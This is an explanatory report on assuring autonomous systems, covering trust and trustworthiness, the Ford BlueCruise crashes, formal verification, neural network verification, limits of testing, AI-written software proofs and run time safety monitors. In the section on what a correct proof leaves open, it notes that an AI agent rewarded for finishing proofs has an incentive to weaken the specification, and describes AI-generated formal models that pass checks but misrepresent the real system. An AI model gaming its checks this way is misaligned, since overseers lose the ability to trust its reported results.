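# Assuring autonomous systems through verification, trust calibration and human oversight

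## What trust, trustworthiness and assurance mean

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, consists of software and often a machine, and chooses and carries out actions with little or no human direction. Suppose such a car has driven itself along a motorway for three hours when it reaches roadworks it cannot handle. It sounds an alarm and gives the person in the driver's seat ten seconds to take over, but that person has had nothing to do all that time and is looking at a phone. Every part of the software may have worked as its designers required, but the car and driver together are still unsafe.

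People can sensibly rely on a system like this only if it behaves as required, its users know how far to trust it, and someone can step in when it fails. In everyday speech people call all of this "trust", but engineers and psychologists use several terms, which the car example helps to distinguish.

### Verification and validation

Engineers start from a specification, an exact statement of what a system must and must not do, and under which conditions. The car's specification might require the alarm to sound at least ten seconds before the car reaches a stretch of road it cannot handle. Verification is checking whether a system meets its specification. For the car, that means measuring, over many approaches to many roadworks, whether the driver always gets at least ten seconds' warning. Validation is checking whether a system that meets its specification serves its users' actual needs.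 For the alarm, that requires testing whether ten seconds is enough for bored people in the driver's seat. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) summarises verification as "Did we build the system right?" and validation as "Did we build the right system?"

Writing the specification can be hard. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the UK Highway Code's rule that drivers who have overtaken should return to the left promptly, but without cutting in. Learner drivers pick up what this means from an instructor, but verification requires a definition in metres and seconds. If someone chooses those numbers badly, a car can pass every check and still cut in on other drivers.

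Two crashes in 2024 show the gap between the two kinds of checking. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In San Antonio and in Philadelphia, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph while Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, was steering and controlling the speed. Three people died. The San Antonio driver had been travelling for about half an hour. BlueCruise is only partial automation, so both drivers were supposed to watch the road throughout, not wait for an alarm to hand back control.

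Investigators found no mechanical defects in either Ford that predated the crash. Ford had designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it would not slow for vehicles the sensors had never registered as moving. At long range the sensors can misclassify a sign or a bridge support as a stopped car, and Ford worried about how braking for nothing would affect surrounding traffic. A camera monitored the driver, and its software counted a driver as distracted after he or she had looked away continuously for more than five seconds. The system warned the San Antonio driver twice in the last half minute before the crash. In the final five seconds he looked at the road for about one second in total, in glances too short to recognise the hazard, but a brief glance was enough to restart the five-second count.

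A Ford spokesperson said the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN story run by the television station KTVZ. That statement addresses the verification question of whether the system meets its specification. Most of what NTSB criticised were design choices, and a car can meet a specification that contains all of them: a timer that a glance could reset, hands-free driving in work zones with reduced speed limits, and a speed-limiting feature that drivers could set to 20 mph over the limit.

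### Trustworthiness

David Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres, proposed a definition of trustworthiness that deals with the bored driver directly. According to Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a system is trustworthy to the extent that:

1. when people employ it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well;
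2. when people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things;
3. the people it is meant to work with will dependably employ it correctly.

The first two parts of Tate's definition assume that people use the system correctly. Under the third, a manufacturer cannot use that assumption to excuse a system that few people can use correctly. Tate gives the example of a car that works well only with a driver who can stay alert through hours of idleness. If hardly anyone can do that, the car is not trustworthy by his definition, however good its software is.

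His other example is software for reading medical images, which helped doctors identify cancers in controlled experiments. In ordinary clinical practice, it raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. One explanation is the "laboratory effect", in which people tend to behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. This makes the third part hard to establish, because a developer may learn little from a trial with attentive volunteers about how people will use the system in everyday work.

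Trustworthiness is therefore a property of a particular pairing of human and machine. The same car could be trustworthy with a professional test driver who gets a break every hour but not with a commuter. Tate concludes that designers have to plan for the human side of the interaction from the beginning, because the machine's side is fixed in hardware and software, and better training or a new display generally cannot fix a bad pairing later.

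Misuse that a designer could have predicted seems to make a system less trustworthy in Tate's sense, even where the user is plainly at fault. The Philadelphia driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, against a legal limit of 0.08, was travelling 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone and was probably using her phone. NTSB named her failure to respond as the probable cause and Ford's poor integration of speed management with BlueCruise as a contributing factor. A car on general sale is meant for the general public, some of whom will drink, speed and look at their phones while driving, so designers can predict this kind of misuse.

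### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards an agent, which can be a machine or another person. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work on the subject often starts from, defines it as the attitude that the agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". Trust therefore requires vulnerability. Someone watching a self-driving car from a café may have opinions about it, but they aren't trusting it, because they don't depend on it for anything.

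Reliance is observable behaviour: following a system's advice or leaving a task to it. Some researchers define trust as a willingness to act, or even as the act itself, but Lee and See keep trust and reliance separate. In the scheme they adopt, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Inferring trust from behaviour alone can therefore be misleading. A driver may trust the car but steer by hand because the trip is too short to justify switching the system on. Another may distrust the system but leave it running because she is busy with something else, or because she trusts her own driving even less.

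Since a system can deserve trust or not, and a user can give it or not, there are four combinations:

| | The user trusts the system | The user distrusts the system |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is trustworthy** | Appropriate use | Disuse: the user gives up a benefit |
| **The system is untrustworthy** | Misuse: the user depends on something that will fail | Appropriate rejection: safe, but the system is of no use |

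Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms misuse and disuse in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to stop monitoring or to make biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

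False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous event is. In a hypothetical example, one stretch of road in a thousand has a real obstacle, and a detector catches 99 obstacles out of 100 but raises a false alarm on one clear stretch in 100. Over 100,000 stretches, the driver hears 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. Only about one alarm in eleven is real despite the detector's 99% accuracy, and many drivers would switch it off. Ford's 65 mph rule looks like a response to the same problem. It spared drivers and the surrounding traffic much unnecessary braking, but it left a gap in the car's abilities that could endanger a driver who trusted the system.

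Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks were not automated. The motorway car fits this description well, because nobody would deliberately design a job in which a person does nothing for three hours and then has to handle a ten-second emergency.

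The table simplifies, because both trust and trustworthiness come in degrees and vary with the task. Calibrated trust matches the system's trustworthiness for the task and conditions at hand. Lee and See add the concepts of resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely a person's trust follows differences in what the system can do. With poor resolution, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how far a person trusts particular functions and modes separately rather than the system as a whole. A Mach-E driver with well-calibrated, specific trust would have expected some help with a stopped car at 50 mph and none from the cruise control at 75 mph. But Ford did not state the 65 mph limit in the owner's manual, so it is hard to see how an ordinary owner could have known to expect this.

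Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibration is applied well beyond the problems it suits. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. A decision aid correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker's trust was warranted, but the decision may still have been a poor one. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration makes sense only when there is a knowable right answer, a stable benchmark for the system's trustworthiness, and a settled set of goals and options. They accept that well-defined problems meet these conditions. Whether a car should brake for a stopped vehicle in its lane is such a problem, and most questions about aircraft and vehicles are similar. The objection is stronger for AI systems that advise people on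 medical or personal choices, where people may still be working out what they want and the advice itself can change it.

### Whose trust is needed

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. A driver's trust in a car is not enough to put it on the road, because the people who approve it, buy it or share the road with it also need grounds for confidence. Tate considers a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence to authorise its use in specified contexts. The confidence required depends on the risks and benefits. He compares machine learning today with early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear.

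People make different decisions about an autonomous system, so they need different evidence. An operator has to judge, moment by moment, whether to leave a task to the machine. Test reports help only a little with this, so the operator also needs a clear interface, training and experience with the system. A military commander has to decide whether to deploy the system, and needs evidence about the conditions of the mission. A buyer wants to know that it is safe and worth the price. Regulators check that it conforms to laws and standards, and may tolerate less risk of injury than a manufacturer or an insurer. The public, including people who will never own the system, wants to know that it will not harm them.

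China's new mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, shows the kind of evidence a regulator can require. 蔺 (2026) reported in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* that it is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. It covers cars at level 3, which drive themselves under certain conditions but may ask the driver to take over, and at level 4, which are more highly automated. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver. Inspectors examine the company's safety processes and the product's safety file, and an outside laboratory then runs confirmation tests on tracks, on public roads and in simulation. Level 3 cars must also monitor whether the driver is able to take over, and manufacturers must tell users clearly what the system can and cannot do. This goes some way towards making Tate's third part a legal requirement. In the United States, by contrast, no minimum federal safety standard covered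 the Mach-E's driver-assistance features when Ford built the two cars.

Evidence that persuades the public may not matter to a regulator. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate notes that this was irrelevant to regulators but might well have affected how safe passengers felt. Abeywickrama and colleagues similarly write that a system must be safe and people must also see it as safe. A system can meet either condition without the other, and a company could in principle work only on making its system seem safe.

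Tate therefore rejects the popular idea of "building trust in" to a system. Trust is an attitude held by several groups of people with different worries, so designers cannot build it in as they can accuracy. Making a system explain itself does not solve the problem, because an explanation that helps an operator rely on the system appropriately will not usually satisfy a regulator. Tate expects developers to need a good deal of trial and error with real users and customers. He would have them replace general talk of trust with a list of who needs to be confident of which claim, how confident, and on what evidence. They would set this out in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use.

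### How the parts depend on one another

Verification and validation show how much trust a system warrants and under which conditions. Trust calibration brings users' trust to that level, but it has no correct target if the checks are missing or wrong. Human oversight addresses problems the checks missed by letting people observe, approve, correct or stop the system.

All of these failed together in the Ford crashes. Three safety organisations had tested the Mach-E's collision warning and automatic braking against stopped vehicles, with good results, but only at speeds up to about 50 mph. Those results were no reason to trust the car to handle a stopped vehicle at 75 mph. NTSB concluded that both drivers still relied on it too much. The drivers were also the system's only oversight, so when they stopped watching the road, nobody else could notice a situation the tests had not covered.

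## Checking a system against its requirements before use

### Turning a requirement into a specification

Every driver understands "keep a safe distance", but nobody can test a car against it without knowing how many metres are safe. Physics gives part of the answer. Suppose two cars are in the same lane and the one in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind, at speed v, carries on for a reaction time t and then brakes with deceleration b, so it needs vt + v²/2b metres to stop. The front car, with speed u and deceleration c, needs u²/2c metres. If the front car can brake at least as hard as the rear car, they will not collide as long as the gap at the start is at least

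d = vt + v²/2b − u²/2c

For two cars travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), with a reaction time of one second and decelerations of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, the formula gives a gap of about 49 metres, which a tester can measure. But the result depends on values that someone had to choose. If worn tyres reduce the rear car's deceleration to 4 m/s², the safe gap becomes 86 metres, and a car that keeps 49 metres will pass the test but may still crash.

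The rule also fails when another driver cuts in 20 metres ahead, because the car then violates it without doing anything wrong. The specification needs an exception for cut-ins, with numerical limits on how long the car may take to restore the gap and how hard it may brake without endangering the traffic behind it.

Abeywickrama and colleagues see two main difficulties in specifying how a car should drive: traffic rules do not exist in a form machines can read, and whether a car obeys them can depend on other people. Under the Highway Code, for example, drivers should not pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down, but whether that happens depends partly on what the other driver does. Abeywickrama and colleagues also describe a warehouse robot with the specification that it must never hit a wall. A program that designs controllers automatically would report that no controller can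 meet this specification, because the specification leaves out the fact that walls stay still, which a person would not think to mention.

Requirements that affect people's trust are harder to write down. Abeywickrama and colleagues imagine a self-driving car in a busy market square, where people wander across the road. The safest option is to wait until the way is completely clear, but that could take all day. Creeping forward works better, but then the specification has to state how close the car may get to people, and no written standard covers the social norms involved. Fairness has several definitions, which can conflict so that no system satisfies them all. In medical imaging, developers may have only a radiologist's label for each image, without the reasons behind it. Software can then match the labels by relying on irrelevant features of the images, as some systems for detecting COVID-19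 did. Requirements can also change while the system stays the same, since developers may need to alter a safe system that people have stopped trusting.

Ordinary engineering requirements written in plain English are also difficult to turn into formal properties automatically, as Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) note in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*. They had a language model draft the properties for nine Lockheed Martin systems and passed the drafts to a program that checks code against them.

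### Model checking and theorem proving

Testing covers the situations someone thought to try, while formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification in every situation the model allows.

Model checking compares a model of a system with its requirements by searching every state the model can reach. Suppose the software that hands a car back to its driver has four modes: self-driving, alarm, driver in control and emergency stop. Its specification requires every alarm to end with either an attentive driver or a stopped car. A model checker starts from the initial state, works out where every possible event could lead, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. If the designers let any touch of the steering wheel cancel the alarm, the search will find a sequence in which the alarm sounds, the driver's knee brushes the wheel,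 and the software gives control to someone who is looking at a phone. The checker reports this sequence as a counterexample. Engineers can check many rules about alarms and displays in this way, but they need experiments with people to find out whether a driver is really attentive.

Model checking is difficult because a system can have so many states. A system with 300 on/off variables has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Model checkers therefore process large groups of states together or search only up to a fixed number of steps. The second method can miss a failure that takes more steps to appear.

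Theorem proving shows that a system meets a requirement by argument rather than by search. Suppose a car's target speed starts at or below a limit L, and at every step a controller sets it to the lower of L and the speed the driver requests. Each new target is then at or below L whatever the driver requests, so the target never exceeds L, however long the car runs. This short proof covers infinitely many cases, but real software needs proofs with thousands of steps, and people make mistakes in long proofs. They therefore write these proofs in a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, in which a small program called the kernel checks every step.

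Proof assistants are the most trustworthy tools of this kind, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, and people have used them to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems. Even experts find the work slow and error-prone. A well-known example is seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code. Its machine-checked proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that experts worked on the specification for years before any proof mattered.

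### Verifying neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of arithmetic that use numbers (parameters) set by training, and it has no rules that an engineer can read. But because it is arithmetic, an engineer can calculate how far its results can vary.

Take a network so small that it has one input x, between 0 and 1, and one unit that computes y = max(0, 2x − 1). The network's output is 3 − y, and the specification requires it to be at least 2. Instead of trying values of x, the verifier passes the whole range through the network:

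- x lies in [0, 1], so 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1]
- taking the maximum with 0 replaces the negative values with 0, so y lies in [0, 1]
- 3 − y therefore lies in [2, 3]

This three-line proof, which uses a method called interval bound propagation, shows that the output is at least 2 for every x. A million tests would have left infinitely many values of x untried.

A verifier that tracks only the range of each quantity loses information about how the quantities are related. Suppose y lies in [0, 1] and a later layer computes y − y, which is always 0. The verifier treats the two terms as independent, so it allows for the first being 0 while the second is 1, and returns the range [−1, 1]. That range is correct but wider than necessary. In a network with many layers, the excess width builds up until the range is too wide to prove anything, even when the network is safe.

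Verifiers have two main remedies, and the best tools use both. The first is to keep a formula for each quantity as well as a range. Where the unit is active, y is 2x − 1, and subtracting that formula from itself gives exactly 0. The second is to split the problem. If the verifier cuts the range of x into 100 equal pieces and bounds each one separately, y varies by at most 0.02 within a piece, so the computed range of y − y is no wider than [−0.02, 0.02]. But cutting each of five inputs into 100 pieces makes ten billion combinations, and a small image has thousands of inputs. For images, verifiers usually split on whether each unit is active. Each unit split this way can also double the work, so they try to settle most cases without splitting.

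The field's standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers trained 45 small neural networks to replace a table of about two gigabytes that listed what to do in each encounter, because the table was too large for some aircraft hardware. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Katz and colleagues verified properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One property was that, within stated ranges, a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved most of the properties they tried, and found an input for which one network violated a different property.

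The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each and still appear in the field's annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the latest edition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The organisers set 18 problems on it, compared with 186 on ACAS Xu. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, so the networks in the competition are still far smaller than the ones behind today's AI agents.

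A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The large penalty suits safety work, where a false proof is much worse than no proof. Verifiers can also have bugs. The developer of one entry blamed its poor result partly on a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Anthropic's AI system Claude wrote most of the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University.

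Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and two machines can round differently. When an output is very close to the limit, the same input may break the specification on one machine and meet it on another. The 2026 organisers re-ran every claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because that environment rounds too.

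The most important limitation for autonomous vehicles is that engineers cannot specify exactly what a camera image should contain. Nobody has a formula for "a picture of a stop sign", so a verifier cannot prove that a network recognises stop signs in general. Instead, it typically takes one picture and proves that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The competition includes 45 such problems on traffic signs. ACAS Xu is easier to specify because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can state exactly which combinations are dangerous. One of the competition's benchmarks contains networks that generate camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance. With such a generator, engineers could write specifications in metres, but their proofs would then depend on how closely the generated images resemble real roads.

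### How much testing can show

When developers cannot prove that a system meets its requirements, they run it and count failures. A short calculation shows how much assurance this can provide.

If a system fails at random at a constant rate of r failures per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). After T hours with no failures, its developers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r if a system with a rate of r or more would have had at most a 5% chance of running that long without failing. This requires e^(−rT) to be at most 0.05, so rT must be at least ln 20, which is 2.996, and the system must run for about 3/r hours.

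For a target of one failure in a thousand hours, the rule requires 3,000 hours without a failure, or about four months of continuous running. But designers of passenger aircraft commonly aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which would require three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies of the system running day and night would still need 340 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the required time rises from 3/r to about 4.7/r, where r is the target failure rate per hour.

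The rule also understates the testing needed, because it assumes that test conditions match real use and that the software does not change. A developer who fixes a bug or retrains a network has a new system, and can count the earlier test hours only with an argument that the change did no harm. Simulators can accumulate hours much faster than real vehicles, but the result then depends on how accurately the simulator represents real use.

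Engineers sometimes try to reach a billion hours between failures by combining parts, but this works only if the parts fail independently. If two independent controllers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Testing a hundred copies of one controller can demonstrate the 100,000-hour figure in about four months. But two programs written to the same specification tend to fail on the same hard cases, and if the specification is wrong, both will be wrong. Showing by testing that they never fail together takes as long as testing the whole system.

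### Road deaths and driverless mileage

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States then had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/r rule, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. To have a good chance of showing that the cars were 20% better, the same fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

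Less serious harms are much easier to measure because they happen more often. Police reports record 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so the 3/r rule gives a required distance of only 3.9 million miles.

Driverless taxis have since covered distances that seemed remote in 2016. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the largest American operator, published a study of 56.7 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat, up to the end of January that year. They compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with airbag deployments and with suspected serious injuries. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The researchers work for Waymo, but they took the crash data from reports that federal regulators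 require.

They did not test for a difference in deaths because so few would be expected. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a record without any deaths would be unremarkable. Waymo's total had reached 127 million miles by September 2025. At the same rate, the expected number of deaths for human drivers over that distance is 1.4, and they would still have a one in four chance of causing none.

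At that pace, the total will pass 275 million miles around the start of 2027 even if the fleet stops growing, so distance is no longer the main obstacle. The 275 million figure assumes no deaths, but a large fleet will eventually be in a fatal crash, if only because someone else drives into one of its cars. City streets also differ from the average American road, and Waymo keeps changing its software. Mileage therefore provides good evidence about injuries in the cities where the cars drive, but it will give a rough estimate of the death rate long before a precise one. The mileage count also starts again from a low number for each new software version or city.

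### Software proofs written by AI

Testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, so making proofs easier to produce would be valuable. Until recently, proofs took so much work that formal verification was limited to small programs such as seL4. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

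In fuzz testing, a program feeds a library huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used open-source software. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a theorem stating that the compiled program will exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Fuzzing could never establish this, since even an input of 100 bytes has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values. Claude wrote the proofs, and the Rocq kernel checked them. The work covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

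OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Where a library had a bug, the theorem was false and could not be proved, so Claude had to find and fix the bug before continuing. It found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading files, that let certain inputs overflow the program's memory.

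No one needs to read 180 million lines of proof, because a proof checker can verify them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that proofs are one of the best uses for language models because it does not matter if the model makes things up. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes an AI agent called Aria that works this way, using each error message to revise its proof. Aria proved all 217 lemmas from RustBelt, a project on the safety of the programming language Rust whose original proofs required great expertise.

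*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports proofs of more than the absence of crashes. AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that attackers who steal today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The 6.5 million lines of proof rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves. The kernel can check the proofs but not whether those specifications and definitions are correct. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and a proof counts only if it uses an approved version of them.

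### What a correct proof leaves open

Tolmach and Klaus point out that a proof checker cannot determine whether the model accurately represents the real system or whether the specification expresses what people want. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing the difficult parts, but their examples are convincing.

An AI system that translates mathematics into Lean made a false statement provable. The statement was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, when the correct value is 45. The system defined x as a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption. Lean's kernel would correctly accept the proof. The same can happen with a car's specification if it assumes two conditions that never hold together. In another study, Lean accepted 89.5% of the formal statements an agent produced,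 but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics. An AI agent rewarded for completing proofs also has an incentive to weaken the specification when the program has a bug.

Formal models can also be wrong without showing obvious errors. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, it produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm that Etcd implements. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across several leading AI models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

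Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this by generating their specifications mechanically from existing tests and by working on the compiled program itself, rather than on an AI's description of it. The difficulty then lay in the tests. *Pre-QED* (2026), a reply to their work, points out that a fuzz test uses a library in one particular way, so a proof about the test can hold while the library still has bugs. For example, a test might read a file once when the bug appears only if a program reads it twice. The reply proposes specifications that cover every legal use of a library, and these have been published for 29 libraries as a challenge to others.

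The proofs also depend on how they model the computer. They cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a simple set of instructions, and leave out faulty hardware and errors that arise when several threads interact. Most servers and many personal computers use x86 processors, for which the same library compiles to different machine code. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 is notably harder to model, and announces what he believes is the first published proof to cover a complete program of this kind running on x86 under Linux.

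These gaps will probably shrink, because AI can help write models and specifications as well as proofs, and engineers can test a model by running it alongside the real program. The gap between software and the physical world is harder to close. A library that reads a distance sensor could be proved never to crash and still report every obstacle as 500 metres away. Similarly, a proof that a car always keeps the 49-metre gap would not ensure safety on ice, where the car cannot brake at 6 m/s². Engineers can add a monitor that checks during operation whether such assumptions still hold, but only for assumptions they have already identified.

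A system can meet its specification and still be unsafe, as Ford's cruise control shows. Its designers had the software ignore, at high speed, vehicles it had never detected moving. If an AI had proved that the software always followed this rule, the proof would have guaranteed that the cruise control did not brake for the stopped cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

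## Monitoring a system in operation and overriding unsafe commands

A self-driving car's controller will still send commands to the brakes and steering in situations its developers never tested. Run time assurance uses a monitor and a fallback to check each command just before it takes effect and change it if it would be unsafe. The monitor only has to handle the car's current situation, whereas tests and proofs done before use have to cover every situation the car might meet.

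### One control cycle

Hobbs and colleagues describe run time assurance as part of a loop that repeats throughout operation. The primary controller, which can be a person, ordinary software or a neural network, proposes a command based on the system's state, such as its position and speed. The monitor then predicts the command's result. If the result is acceptable, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the run time assurance system alters the command or replaces it with one from a backup controller.

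Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) straight towards a wall 45 metres away. It can brake at 5 m/s², so its stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2 × 5) metres, or 40 metres at 20 m/s. The controller issues a command every half second, and its next command is to accelerate at 2 m/s². The car would then cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 m/s, leaving 34.75 metres to the wall when it needs 44.1 to stop, so the monitor rejects the command. Holding a steady speed would also be unsafe, because it would leave 35 metres when the car needs 40. If the car brakes fully instead, it slows to 17.5 m/s and has 35.6 metres left when it needs 30.6.

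The rejected command would have made a crash unavoidable, though not within the half second. A monitor that only checked whether the car was about to touch the wall would have missed this. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set from the safe set. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no rule, which for this car means any speed at any distance short of the wall. The safe set contains only states from which the car can keep obeying the rule forever. A car two feet from the wall at 100 mph is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

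For the braking car, the safe set consists of all states in which the distance to the wall, d, is at least v²/10. The spare distance is

h = d − v²/10

and the car is in the safe set when h is zero or more. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. In the example it is 5 metres both before and after the half second of braking. A set with this property is forward invariant: a system that starts inside it and follows the given controller never leaves.

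This is enough to prove that the car never hits the wall, because in each cycle the monitor either passes a command that keeps the car in the safe set or brakes, which also keeps it there.

### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s, switches completely from the primary controller to the backup. If x is the current state, u_des is the command the primary controller wants, u_b is the backup's command and F predicts the next state, the command that reaches the brakes is

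u_act = u_des if F(x, u_des) is in the safe set, and u_b otherwise

For the car, u_des is +2 m/s², u_b is −5 m/s², and the monitor chooses −5.

A car facing a wall has a simple formula for its safe set. For more complex systems, such a formula is hard to find and usually leaves out many safe states, so the backup takes over more often than it needs to. The monitor can instead simulate the backup in every cycle. It predicts where the proposed command would lead, simulates the backup from there, and accepts the command if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a state known to be safe. For a car, this could be a standstill. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers might use a circle that it can fly indefinitely. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system simulates its recovery manoeuvre in flight. Simulation needs more computing power during operation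 than a formula does, and its predictions become less reliable further into the future.

Switching between controllers can make a system move jerkily. If the primary controller kept commanding acceleration, the car in the example would brake fully for three seconds, until it had slowed to 5 m/s. The monitor would then allow half a second of acceleration before applying full braking again. Engineers can prevent this rapid switching by returning control only when the system is well inside the safe set. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did this for a neural network that balanced a pendulum upright. Their monitor calculated an index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which they estimated the backup could recover. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and kept control until the index fell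 below 0.1.

### Making the smallest safe change

Full braking is more than the car needs at this point. Braking at 2.42 m/s² for half a second would leave it 35.3 metres from the wall with a stopping distance of 35.3 metres. With no distance to spare, the car would have to brake fully from then on.

A control barrier function makes the intervention more gradual by limiting how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set. The function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the command has to satisfy

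dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. When h is large, the system may use up its margin quickly, but when h reaches zero it may not shrink any further. For h to count as a control barrier function, some command within the system's physical limits must satisfy this condition everywhere in the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues give a more general version in which another increasing function of h can replace γh. The filter then solves

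u_act = the available u that minimises |u − u_des|², subject to dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

For the car, dh/dt equals −v − vu/5, where u is the acceleration, so the condition becomes u ≤ 5(γh/v − 1). With γ = 1 per second, h = 5 metres and v = 20 m/s, the car has to brake at 3.75 m/s² or harder. The filter selects u = −3.75 m/s², the permitted value closest to the +2 m/s² that the primary controller requested. Full braking keeps h constant, which always satisfies the condition, so the filter always has a permitted command.

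The gentler response has to start earlier. At 20 m/s, this filter would begin to reduce the proposed acceleration 68 metres from the wall, whereas the Simplex monitor would allow it until about 54 metres. A larger γ delays the intervention, but it can delay it too long because the condition applies at each instant, while a computer holds its command for a whole cycle. With γ = 4, the condition would let the car hold its speed at 45 metres, but after half a second at that speed the car could no longer stop before the wall. The designer therefore has to use shorter cycles or a larger safety margin.

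Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) write in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that finding a valid barrier function for a complex system with limited controls is still an open problem, and that for some systems it is difficult to guarantee that the filter will finish its calculation in time. A filter therefore needs a backup controller for cycles in which it finds no answer.

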